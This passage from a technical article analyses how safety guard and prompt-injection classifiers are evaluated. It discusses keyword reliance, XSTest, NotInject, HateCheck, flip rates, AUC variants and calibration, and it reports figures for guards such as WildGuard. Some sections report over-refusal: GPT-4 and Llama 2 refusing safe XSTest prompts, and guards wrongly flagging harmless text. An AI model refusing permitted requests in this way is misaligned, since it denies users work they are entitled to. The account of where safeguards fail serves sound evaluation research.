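But the edit that changes the label also changes some words, and those may be keywords too. A guard that had learned to treat "Python" as a sign of safety would classify this pair correctly for the wrong reason. XSTest also can't test WildGuard's tendency to associate commands with harm, because every prompt in it is a question. It may even hide a different weakness, since "kill" could push WildGuard toward a "harmful" verdict while "How do I" pushes it back toward "safe". Tasawong and colleagues' figures imply that WildGuard wrongly flagged only about 3 of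 XSTest's 250 safe prompts. It may have classified them by their meaning, or the question words may have cancelled out the alarming ones. Its recall of 91.5% on the unsafe questions shows that question words alone don't get a prompt past it.

Refusal rates also vary too much across the ten prompt types for their average to mean much. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those refusals were for prompts about fictional characters' private details. Llama 2, with its original safety instruction, fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in harmless contexts but only 3 of the 25 about public figures and institutions. Each type has only 25 prompts, so one prompt changes a model's score on that type by 4 percentage points, and small differences between models may be due to chance.

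Some labels are also open to dispute. Röttger and colleagues concede that refusing requests about fictional violence may be worthwhile, because users can disguise real requests as fiction. If an operator adopted that policy, its guard would lose points on XSTest for following it.

Published contrast sets also become less useful as tests when developers train on them. Li and Liu included all 450 XSTest prompts in the training data for their guard, InjecGuard, so its score on XSTest would not show how it handles unfamiliar prompts. They counted even the unsafe prompts as benign, presumably because a harmful request isn't a prompt injection.

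Both test suites come with the warning that they have "negative predictive power", a term from the 2020 paper on contrast sets. A failure reveals a specific weakness, but a pass only shows that this weakness is absent. For example, a guard that passes XSTest has only been shown to cope with the alarming words the test's writers thought of, in short English questions.

### Adding trigger words step by step

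If a guard relies on keywords, it should wrongly flag harmless text more often when the text contains more of them. Li and Liu built NotInject around this prediction. They listed 113 words typical of prompt injections. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 113 harmless sentences with one of these trigger words each, 113 with two and 113 with three. A language model checked the sentences for anything that might work as an attack, and people reviewed them.

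The first three columns of figures below give the share of NotInject sentences that each model correctly passed. The last two use other datasets and give the share of ordinary benign prompts passed and the share of attacks caught.

| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Ordinary prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
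| ProtectAIv2 | 76.1% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.3% | 92.9% | 79.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 95.2% | 28.3% |

ProtectAIv2 comes closest to the expected pattern. It passed most ordinary prompts, somewhat fewer sentences with one trigger word, and fewer than half of those with two or three.

PromptGuard has the worst scores on NotInject, but it isn't clear how much trigger words contributed to them. It also flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary prompts, so it might have flagged many of the NotInject sentences even without trigger words. LlamaGuard3's high NotInject score may reflect how seldom it flags anything rather than resistance to trigger words, since it missed most of the attacks. The 50% that Li and Liu give as the level of random guessing is a poor benchmark, because a guard that flagged nothing would score 100%.

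NotInject would be easier to interpret if it included a matching set of prompts with no trigger words. The ordinary prompts in the table are an imperfect substitute because they come from other sources, so going from no trigger words to one also changes the dataset.

Even within NotInject, the mix of topics changes with the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the sentences with one trigger word, 49 of those with two and 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 30 to 41. A guard that struggles with technical language would therefore appear to get worse as trigger words are added.

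The change in topics probably doesn't explain most of ProtectAIv2's decline. Its score fell by 28 points between one word and two, when the number of everyday questions changed little, and by only 2 points between two words and three, when that number fell by more than half. LakeraGuard's score held steady between one word and two, then fell by 13 points with the third word. The topics also changed most at that step, so either the topics or the third word could be responsible.

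A tester could remove the doubt by writing each sentence in four versions that make the same request but contain zero, one, two or three trigger words. The tester could then compare versions of the same sentence.

### Edits with a control

Changing a keyword in an existing text keeps the topic and source fixed. The tester makes an edit that doesn't change the true label, runs the guard on both versions, and measures the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose verdict changes. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the flip rate. *When Refusal Looks Safe* reports two guards with similar F1 scores, 75.9% and 74.0%, but flip rates of 37.7% and 5.6%.

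A flip doesn't prove that the keyword mattered, though. If a text's score lies close to the threshold, almost any edit can tip it over. Röttger and colleagues noticed this with chat models, where trivial changes to a prompt sometimes turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse. The tester therefore needs a control edit, which changes the text in the same way but with a word that has no association with either label. The quantity of interest is the difference:

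excess flip rate = flip rate with keywords − flip rate with control words

Suppose adding a harm-associated word to each of 100 safe prompts changes 18 of a guard's verdicts, and adding an unassociated word in the same place changes 6. The excess flip rate is the difference, 12 percentage points. Reporting only the 18% would overstate the effect of harm-associated words, because the guard also changes some verdicts when the added word is unassociated with harm.

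Tasawong and colleagues ran two controlled tests on WildGuard and NemoGuard. In the first, they strung harm-associated words from each guard's training data into meaningless lists, with lists of random words as the control. In the second, they appended safe-associated words to harmful prompts, with random words again as the control. The guards generally wrongly flagged more of the meaningless lists when the lists had more harm-associated words, and they missed more of the harmful prompts when the prompts had more safe-associated words.

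The second test is easier to interpret because the correct verdict is clear. A request to shame a teenager in public remains harmful whatever words follow it. The correct verdict on a meaningless list is less obvious, though Tasawong and colleagues count every such list as safe. Their example begins "controversial target from against". Nobody could act on that, but a cautious human moderator might still wonder what the sender wanted. Guards are also rarely trained on such lists, so their verdicts on them may be a poor guide to how they classify sentences.

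The choice of control words matters in both tests. Tasawong and colleagues drew theirs at random from the model's vocabulary. Language model vocabularies typically include word fragments and words from other languages, whereas the keywords were mostly common English words, since LMI favors those. Part of the difference between the two kinds of text could therefore come from how familiar the words were. A stricter control would use words that are as common in the training data as the keywords but have an LMI near zero.

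Swapping words inside real sentences produces more natural test inputs than word lists do. HateCheck does this on a large scale with templates such as "I hate [group]", which it fills in with the names of seven groups. Röttger and colleagues had 421 texts per group that differed only in the name. One classifier, trained on tweets, labeled 73.9% of the texts about gay people correctly but only 34.9% of those about women. Topic and phrasing can't account for that difference, because they were the same for both groups.

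Perspective's accuracy on the same texts was close to 80% for every group, but this doesn't show that group names have no influence on it. It wrongly flagged 46% of positive statements about these groups, such as "I love [group]", and 16% of neutral ones. If every group name raises the score by a similar amount, replacing one with another doesn't change the result, so a swap meant to reveal reliance on a keyword has to use a replacement that isn't a keyword itself.

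### Filling all four cells

An edit shows how a keyword affects texts with one label. A fully crossed set covers both labels, with and without the keyword, and keeps the topic the same throughout. The four example prompts used earlier to illustrate the cells don't meet this standard, since they range from murder to boiling an egg. Four prompts about one topic could look like this:

| | With "kill" | Without "kill" |
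|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "How do I kill the alarm in a shop I want to rob?" | "How do I switch off the alarm in a shop I want to rob?" |
| Safe | "How do I kill the alarm in the shop I run?" | "How do I switch off the alarm in the shop I run?" |

Within each row, the keyword changes while the label stays the same, and within each column the reverse is true. A full test set would contain many such groups of four, covering different topics and keywords.

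Two invented guards show why all four cells are necessary. The figures are the percentages of prompts that each guard flags.

| Cell | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with keyword | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful, without keyword | 90 | 50 |
| Safe, with keyword | 30 | 30 |
| Safe, without keyword | 30 | 5 |

Guard A flags too many safe prompts, but keywords have no effect on it, while Guard B relies heavily on keywords. Both guards get the same result on a test like NotInject, which has only safe texts that contain keywords. They also get the same result on a contrast set in which every text contains the keyword, flagging 90% of the harmful texts and 30% of the safe ones. On data where keywords mostly match the labels, as in a typical in-distribution test, Guard B looks better because it flags just as many harmful prompts and far fewer safe ones.

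A little algebra explains this. Let y be 1 for harmful texts and 0 for safe ones, and let k be 1 if the keyword is present and 0 if it is absent. The flagged share in any cell is

F(y, k) = a + b·y + c·k + d·y·k

Here a is the share of safe texts without the keyword that the guard flags. The label effect, b, is how much higher that share is for harmful texts without the keyword. The keyword effect, c, is how much the keyword adds to the share of safe texts flagged, and d is how much more it adds for harmful texts than for safe ones. The values of a, b, c and d are 30, 60, 0 and 0 points for Guard A, and 5, 45, 25 and 15 points for Guard B.

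There are four unknowns, and each cell gives one equation. In-distribution data with only congruent examples gives a and the sum a + b + c + d, so the label effect can't be separated from the keyword effect. A contrast set with the keyword in every text gives a + c and the same sum. Neither dataset shows how much of the guard's behavior comes from the keyword.

Three cells would be enough if the keyword had the same effect on safe and harmful prompts (d = 0), but assuming this is risky. Suppose a tester skips the harmful prompts without keywords, which are the hardest to write. For Guard B, the keyword adds 25 points among safe prompts, so the tester would subtract 25 from the 90% catch rate for harmful prompts with keywords and expect the guard to catch 65% of the missing group, when it would actually catch 50%.

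HateCheck happens to contain four tests that nearly form such a set, with slurs as the keyword. The table gives the share of texts Perspective flagged, calculated from the accuracies Röttger and colleagues report.

| | With a slur | Without a slur |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 66.0% ("You are just a [slur] to me") | 98.6% ("I hate [group]") |
| Not hateful | 71.6% (reclaimed slurs) | 46.0% ("I love [group]") |

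Among texts with slurs, Perspective flagged a larger share of the harmless ones than of the hateful ones, which is a serious failure in itself. The keyword effects are harder to believe. Slurs appear to raise the flagged share by 26 points among harmless texts and lower it by 33 points among hateful ones. Averaging the two effects would suggest that slurs hardly affect Perspective's flagging.

However, the texts in the four cells differ in more than whether they contain slurs. The hateful texts without slurs are openly hateful, so they are easy to catch, but many of those with slurs are less direct. The harmless texts without slurs name the groups that hateful posts attack, and those names may also be keywords. Röttger and colleagues designed each test to probe one ability and didn't intend these comparisons. In a crossed set, each row would contain the same sentence twice, once with the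 slur and once with a neutral name for the group.

Matching also makes the estimates more precise, because the tester can compare verdicts within each pair. Suppose a test has 100 groups of four, and adding the keyword changes the verdict on 25 safe prompts, always from "safe" to "harmful". The estimated effect is 25 points, with a standard error of about 4. That is precise enough to show that keywords affect this guard's verdicts, but not to rank it against another guard whose effect is 20 points. Reporting the flip rate beside the effect also helps, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the effect. If the keyword turned 15 verdicts to "harmful" and 5 to "safe", the effect would be 10 points and the flip rate 20%.

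A guard can still pass a crossed set by matching keywords. The word "rob" occurs in both harmful prompts about the alarm, so a guard that flags every prompt with "rob" would get all four right. The calculated label effect would include this keyword matching, so the guard would seem to understand the prompts. Writers can reduce the problem by expressing the harmful purpose in many ways.

The alarm example also works because "kill" there just means "switch off" and is easy to replace. A writer can avoid the word in "How do I kill a person?" only by using a euphemism, which a guard might miss because it is vaguer. A crossed set therefore tests only the less typical uses of words that matter to the meaning.

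Style words suit the design much better, because almost any request can take the form of a question or a command:

| | Command | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Write a letter that threatens my tenant." | "How do I write a letter that threatens my tenant?" |
| Safe | "Write a letter that thanks my tenant." | "How do I write a letter that thanks my tenant?" |

The same four prompts would work for guards with opposite keyword associations. For WildGuard, the conflicting examples are the safe command and the harmful question. If NemoGuard associates questions with harm, as its keyword ratios suggest, its conflicting examples are the safe question and the harmful command. Both guards are tested on all four prompts, so neither gets an easier test because of its training data.

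Average accuracy on a crossed set does not estimate accuracy in use, because the tester decides how many prompts go into each cell. Most chatbots probably receive far more safe prompts than harmful ones, and far more prompts without alarming words than with them. To predict how many errors users would see, an operator would have to weight each cell's error rate by how often such prompts arrive.

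## Choosing error measures and thresholds

To predict the errors users will see, an operator needs error rates that stay stable when the share of harmful prompts changes. Recall and the false positive rate are stable as long as the prompts within each label stay similar, because recall uses only harmful prompts and the false positive rate uses only harmless ones. Precision uses both, so it changes with the share of harmful prompts, and so does F1, which combines precision and recall.

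### From precision to a false positive rate

Tasawong and colleagues report recall, precision and F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but not false positive rates. For a test set with H harmful and S safe prompts, recall R and precision P determine the false positive rate F:

F = R × (H / S) × (1 − P) / P

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts and 100 safe ones. WildGuard's recall on it was 99.0%, so it caught 99 of the harmful prompts. Its precision was 68.8%, which means those 99 were 68.8% of the 144 prompts it flagged, and the other 45 were safe. The table repeats this calculation for four more test sets and for NemoGuard. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the class counts for those four sets.

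| Test set | Harmful / safe prompts | WildGuard recall | WildGuard precision | WildGuard false positive rate | NemoGuard false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 200 / 250 | 91.5% | 98.4% | 1% | 15% |
| WildGuardTest | 754 / 971 | 85.1% | 92.6% | 5% | 8% |
| ToxicChat | 362 / 2,491 | 91.2% | 57.4% | 10% | 2% |
| OpenAIMod | 522 / 1,158 | 95.8% | 58.2% | 31% | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 / 100 | 99.0% | 68.8% | 45% | 26% |

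ToxicChat has versions of different sizes. The table uses the one that Liu and colleagues counted, with 362 harmful prompts, because the recall that Tasawong and colleagues report for each of their six guards is consistent with that number.

WildGuard has almost the same precision on ToxicChat and OpenAIMod, but its false positive rate, the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags, is three times as high on OpenAIMod. The precisions are similar only because harmful prompts make up 31% of OpenAIMod and 13% of ToxicChat. On JailbreakBench, WildGuard's precision and false positive rate are both higher than on either of the other datasets.

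The conversion also shows a link with keywords that is not visible in precision. The table lists the test sets by how common WildGuard's safe-associated words are in their safe prompts, starting with XSTest, where they are most common. WildGuard's false positive rate rises from each test set to the next. NemoGuard's rates show no such pattern when the test sets are ordered by its own safe-associated words, and the five test sets differ in too many other ways to show that keywords cause the rise in WildGuard's rate.

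ORBench is probably an exception to WildGuard's pattern. If it had 683 harmful prompts, the number Tasawong and colleagues give for another experiment, WildGuard wrongly flagged about 1,000 safe ones. The safe prompts came from the benchmark's "hard" subset, but the paper doesn't state how many there were, so the false-positive rate is unknown. ORBench would fit the pattern only if there were at least 10,000 safe prompts.

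### When harmful prompts are rare

On a chatbot that receives few harmful prompts, a guard's precision can be far lower than on a test set. If a share π of the prompts is harmful, precision is

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 is harmful and a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts. At the rates measured on JailbreakBench, WildGuard would flag 99 harmful prompts and about 4,450 safe ones, so its precision would be about 2%. At its XSTest rates, it would flag 92 harmful prompts and about 119 safe ones, for a precision of 44%, compared with 98.4% on XSTest itself.

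A false positive rate describes one kind of safe text, and the rate can differ even between test sets that sound similar. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 existing guards and their own, LLaDA-Guard, on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, against about 1% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which also contain alarming words. Neither rate predicts how often a guard would wrongly flag safe text in a real service, because both sets use safe prompts designed to be difficult.

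### When scores move but their order doesn't

A keyword shift can move scores across a fixed threshold without changing their order. Suppose a guard gives four safe prompts scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and four harmful prompts scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all eight correctly.

In new data, every prompt contains a harm-associated word that adds 1 to the logit for "unsafe". The safe prompts now score 0.23, 0.40, 0.54 and 0.64, and the harmful ones score 0.80, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.96. The guard flags two safe prompts, so its accuracy falls to 75%. Its AUC is still 1, because every harmful prompt scores above every safe one. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would bring accuracy back to 100%.

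Real guards show similar gaps between ranking and verdicts, though not necessarily because of keywords. Lek and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, alongside F1 at a threshold of 0.5. On responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma had an area of 90.9% but an F1 of 26.2%. It ranked the responses well, but most of the harmful ones probably scored below 0.5.

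The two measures can also rank guards differently. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard had an area of 89.8% and an F1 of 68.9%, while LLaDA-Guard had a lower area (84.5%) but a higher F1 (77.6%). Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which may have lowered its precision.

Unlike AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the share of harmful prompts, because precision does. A guard with random scores would get an area of about 13% on the version of ToxicChat in the table and 44% on XSTest, because those are the shares of harmful prompts in the two datasets.

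### Setting the threshold

Tuning the threshold on the new data shows what the guard could achieve after an adjustment, but users get the threshold that the operator set before the data changed. It's therefore useful to set the threshold on in-distribution data, keep it fixed, and report recall and the false positive rate on the new data together with AUC. If the error rates get worse but AUC holds, a new threshold may be enough. If AUC falls as well, the guard is separating harmful from safe texts less well, and a new threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other.

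Lek and colleagues defend a threshold of 0.5 by arguing that operators often don't know the share of harmful prompts, which they would need to choose the best threshold. That is a fair objection to tuning for F1. But an operator who wants to flag at most 1% of safe prompts can set the threshold using only a sample of safe prompts, without knowing how common harmful ones are.

A threshold chosen on one dataset may not work the same way on another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. The paper sets this threshold on development data so that the guard decides at least 80% of cases. When trained without a special loss for calibration, the guard decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three new benchmarks.

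Adjusting the threshold has little effect on some guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from one guard, which reasons about images and text before it answers, were at zero or one. That guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%. Tasawong and colleagues found that WildGuard was extremely confident whether it was right or wrong, so moving its threshold moderately would change few verdicts.

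### AUC by keyword

In the example with eight prompts, the keyword was in every text. Usually it is in only some of them, and then it can change the ranking too. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three AUCs for finding such changes in toxicity classifiers. They compared comments that mention a particular group of people, the "subgroup", with all other comments, the "background". *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, defines two of these measures for any term that might bias a classifier, so a keyword can define the subgroup:

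- **Subgroup AUC** compares harmful texts with the keyword and safe texts with the keyword.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmful texts without the keyword and safe texts with it.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmful texts with the keyword and safe texts without it.

For a harm-associated keyword, BPSN AUC covers the two conflicting cells, so it falls when the guard relies too heavily on the word. BNSP AUC covers the two congruent cells. For a safe-associated keyword, BNSP AUC covers the conflicting cells and BPSN AUC covers the congruent ones.

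Suppose a guard gives three texts in each cell these scores:

| | With keyword | Without keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 |
| Safe | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |

Subgroup AUC is 1, since every harmful text with the keyword scores above every safe text with it. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC compares harmful texts without the keyword to safe texts with it. The harmful text scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so BPSN AUC is 0.67.

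A single AUC for all 12 texts would be 0.92, and on real data the overall AUC could barely show the problem. If only 2% of safe texts contained the keyword and half of the harmful texts lacked it, the conflicting pairs would make up 1% of all pairs, and the overall AUC would be 0.997.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on 77,000 comments made from templates with 50 identity terms. For "homosexual", the early version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic comments with the word from harmless ones, but a harmless comment with the word scored higher than a toxic comment without it more than half the time. For the newer version, Perspective's developers added harmless training comments containing identity terms, and the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91.

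Borkan and colleagues found lower values and more variation between groups on real comments, which people had labeled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. The newer version improved mainly on comments under 100 characters, where the developers had added the most data.

A keyword can also influence scores without pulling down any of the three AUCs. In one simulation by Borkan and colleagues, the scores of all subgroup texts rose slightly, and BPSN AUC was still 0.99. They therefore added the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label:

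gap = ½ − P(a text without the keyword scores higher than one with it)

A gap of 0 means that texts with the keyword score neither higher nor lower overall than texts without it, and 0.5 means that they always score higher. In the simulation, the gap was 0.42. For "queer", the early Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 but a gap of 0.28 among harmless comments, so the gap is a more sensitive sign of reliance on a keyword than the BPSN AUC. However, it can't exceed 0.5, which it already reaches for both labels in the table of 12 scores, so it couldn't show a stronger effect there.

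The AUCs and the gap don't show why scores differ, so they are easier to interpret on a crossed test set than on ordinary data. Each keyword has its own set of values, which a tester may want to combine, for example with a power mean.

### Why pinned AUC was abandoned

Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed a single measure, pinned AUC. To calculate it, a tester combines the texts that contain a term with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset, then computes one AUC for the mixture. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues explained why they no longer recommended the measure in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019).

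Pinned AUC is a weighted average of the three AUCs described above and a fourth for the background alone. Each AUC is weighted by the share of pairs it covers, so the weights depend on how many harmful and safe texts contain the term. To demonstrate this, Borkan and colleagues randomly removed half of the harmless comments containing "gay" from their template set. The early Perspective model's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model hadn't changed.

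This flaw is especially serious for harm-associated keywords. In data that resemble the training set, few safe texts contain such a word, so the comparison that would reveal the problem gets little weight. BPSN AUC doesn't depend on the number of texts in each cell, but it becomes imprecise when very few safe texts contain the keyword.

### Calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin:

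ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. If a guard gave 100 verdicts, each with 95% confidence, and got 80 right, its ECE would be 15%.

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards and found that most were overconfident. Of the six guards they tested on prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE, 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on OpenAIMod. The original Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 9.0% on OpenAIMod to 68.1% on harmful prompts from HarmBench. A guard's average ECE therefore gives little indication of how far to trust its confidence on a new dataset.

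Measurements of the same model also vary between studies. Lek and colleagues measured WildGuard's ECE at 20.6% on OpenAIMod and 8.0% on ToxicChat, where Liu and colleagues had found 33.8% and 19.8%. Across these two datasets and XSTest, both groups found the highest ECE on OpenAIMod and the lowest on XSTest.

ECE adds little information beyond the error rate when a guard's confidence is almost always near 100%. Tasawong and colleagues' figures imply that WildGuard misclassified 4% of XSTest, 10% of ToxicChat and 23% of OpenAIMod. Lek and colleagues report ECE values of 3%, 8% and 21% for the same datasets.

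Calibration also depends on the share of harmful prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are harmful, and nine in ten prompts with a score of 0.9 really are harmful. If the harmful share falls to 1 in 100 and nothing else changes, only about 8% of prompts with that score will be harmful. ECE measured on one test set, like precision, therefore may not hold on another with a different share of harmful prompts.

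Fixes applied after training have had limited success. Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same number to make a guard less confident. It changes neither the order of the scores nor any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't undo the errors that keywords cause. Liu and colleagues tuned this number on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets, but WildGuard's average ECE fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. XSTest may have been a poor choice for WildGuard, which makes few mistakes on it.

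They also tried contextual calibration, which adjusts a guard's probabilities using the ones it gives for an input with no content, here a space. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for the other five guards but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%. WildGuard gave the space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction pushed its other verdicts strongly toward "unsafe".

In a related test, Liu and colleagues replaced the space with the word "unsafe". Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, which reverses its verdict at a threshold of 0.5. WildGuard's fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%. This small change doesn't rule out that WildGuard relies on keywords, because "unsafe" may not be one of the words it learned to associate with harm.

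### False positives need recall beside them

Lek and colleagues ran eight guards on NotInject. The first three columns of figures show the share of sentences each guard wrongly flagged, by number of trigger words. A guard that seldom flags anything does well on NotInject, so the last column gives the recall that Tasawong and colleagues measured on WildGuardTest, for the guards they tested.

| Guard | One word | Two words | Three words | Recall on WildGuardTest |
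|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% | – |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% | 85.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% | – |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% | 77.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% | 65.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.2% (9B version) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard both have perfect scores, but probably for different reasons. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed more than half of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest. Lek and colleagues don't say which of ShieldGemma's three sizes they ran on NotInject, but the largest and smallest did even worse on their mixed benchmarks, with an average F1 of about 35%. Part of the weakness may come from how people test ShieldGemma, because it checks a text against only one policy at a time. Liu and colleagues left it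 out of their comparison for that reason.

LLaDA-Guard, which classifies a text by whether it is more plausible as a safe or an unsafe one, had the highest average F1 (84.9%) on the same benchmarks, so its zeros probably don't result from flagging almost nothing.

Among the four guards with a known recall, those that caught more harmful prompts also wrongly flagged more sentences with three trigger words, so some of the differences in the table may reflect how readily each guard flags anything. Granite Guardian, which had the steepest rise, also wrongly flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in PHTest with its smaller version and 27% with its larger one.

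NotInject is also an easy test for most of these guards, because a guard trained mainly on harmful requests may never have learned to associate words such as "ignore" with harm.

### How much a few errors can show

Each column of the NotInject table covers 113 sentences, so one error changes the score by 0.88 percentage points. Even a guard that makes no errors could have an actual false positive rate well above zero. If the actual rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 113 texts, this chance falls to 5% when p is 2.6%, so a perfect score in one column rules out only rates above 2.6%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a perfect score on all 339 sentences rules out rates above 0.9%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe texts with no errors.

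Granite Guardian's rise from 2 errors to 12 is probably real, since the difference is 8.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 3. Lek and colleagues also describe Qwen3Guard and WildGuard as more defensive when there are more trigger words, but Qwen3Guard's errors rose only from 0 to 4 and WildGuard's from 1 to 3. Even if the number of trigger words made no difference, Qwen3Guard's four errors would all fall in the same one of the two columns about 12% of the time.

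Small errors in the estimated false positive rate affect precision most when harmful prompts are rare. WildGuard wrongly flagged 3 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which is consistent with an actual false positive rate of about 0.2% to 3.5%. If 1 prompt in 100 is harmful and recall is 91.5%, its precision could be anywhere from 21% to 79%.

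## Combining the results into one number

A thorough test of a safeguard model produces a table of error rates, but people who run leaderboards or buy guards usually want one score per guard. The common ways of combining these rates into a score can rank the same guards differently.

Three new invented guards make the differences easy to see. The figures are the percentages of texts that each one classifies correctly.

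| Cell | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with keyword (congruent) | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| Harmful, without keyword (conflicting) | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| Safe, with keyword (conflicting) | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Safe, without keyword (congruent) | 99 | 99 | 80 |

Guard A misses 40% of the harmful requests that avoid the keyword. Guard B blocks 40% of the safe requests that contain it. Guard C is mediocre on every kind of request, but the keyword doesn't affect its accuracy.

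### Average accuracy and the drop

The simplest summary is mean OOD accuracy, the average over K new datasets:

mean OOD accuracy = (1/K) × Σ acc_k

Take one new dataset in which half the texts are harmful and a share q of each class is conflicting. Guard A gets 98.5% of the congruent texts right on average and 75% of the conflicting ones, so its accuracy is

(1 − q) × 98.5 + q × 75 = 98.5 − 23.5q

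Guard B has the same formula, because its two weak spots are A's with the labels exchanged. The two guards therefore have the same average accuracy at every value of q, although one lets harm through and the other blocks harmless users. Guard C, which keywords don't affect, scores 80% at every q. It overtakes A and B only when q exceeds 18.5 / 23.5, or about 0.79, which means most of the dataset must be conflicting examples.

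Many papers report the drop instead:

drop = acc_ID − acc_OOD

If 10% of each class is conflicting in the in-distribution data and 50% in the new data, the accuracy of Guards A and B falls from 96.2% to 86.8%, a drop of 9.4 points. Guard C's accuracy doesn't drop at all, so it looks the most robust even though it is the least accurate guard on the new data. For A and B, the drop in points is 23.5 times the change in q, so a tester who picks a dataset with a larger share of conflicting examples will report a larger drop for the same guard.

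Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, describe the same difficulty with two hypothetical image classifiers. One falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new images, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. They propose comparing each model with what its in-distribution accuracy would predict:

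effective robustness = acc_OOD − β(acc_ID)

Here β is a trend fitted to other models. Taori and colleagues used 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, without any method meant to improve robustness. They converted both accuracies to logits, so that a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 70% to 71%, and then fitted a straight line.

Suppose the trend for guards predicts 84% accuracy on the new data for a guard with 96.2% in-distribution accuracy, and 65% for a guard with 80%. Effective robustness is then 2.8 points for A and B and 15 points for C. A and B tie under any trend, because the formula uses only in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and they are equal on both. Fitting a trend is also harder for guards than for ImageNet classifiers, because guards rarely share a training set and so rarely have a common in-distribution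 test.

A model's effective robustness can rise even as it makes more errors on every dataset. This can happen when a new training method lowers both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but lowers in-distribution accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of the altered model minus that of the original. In a test of consistency across video frames, classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images averaged 6.7 points above the trend, but their average relative robustness, for one common type of network, was −8.5 points.

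F1 does separate Guards A and B, for a questionable reason. In 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe texts from the new data, Guard A misses 210 and wrongly flags 55, while Guard B misses 60 and wrongly flags 205. Both make 265 errors. But A's F1 is 85.6% and B's is 87.6%. A rearranged formula shows why:

1 − F1 = (missed + wrongly flagged) / (harmful + flagged)

The numerators are equal, but Guard B flags 1,145 texts and Guard A only 845, so B's errors get divided by a larger number. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, calls it odd to reward a model for flagging more texts, which is not good in itself. An operator who cares more about missed harm can explicitly give it more weight.

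### The worst cell and the power mean

The worst-cell score ignores everything except the guard's weakest cell:

worst-cell score = min(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

The four values are the accuracies in the four cells. Guards A and B score 60 and Guard C scores 80. Unlike with an average, a tester can't raise this score by adding easy texts. But it doesn't show whether the weakest cell contains harmful or safe prompts, and a guard with 60% in every cell would score the same as Guard A.

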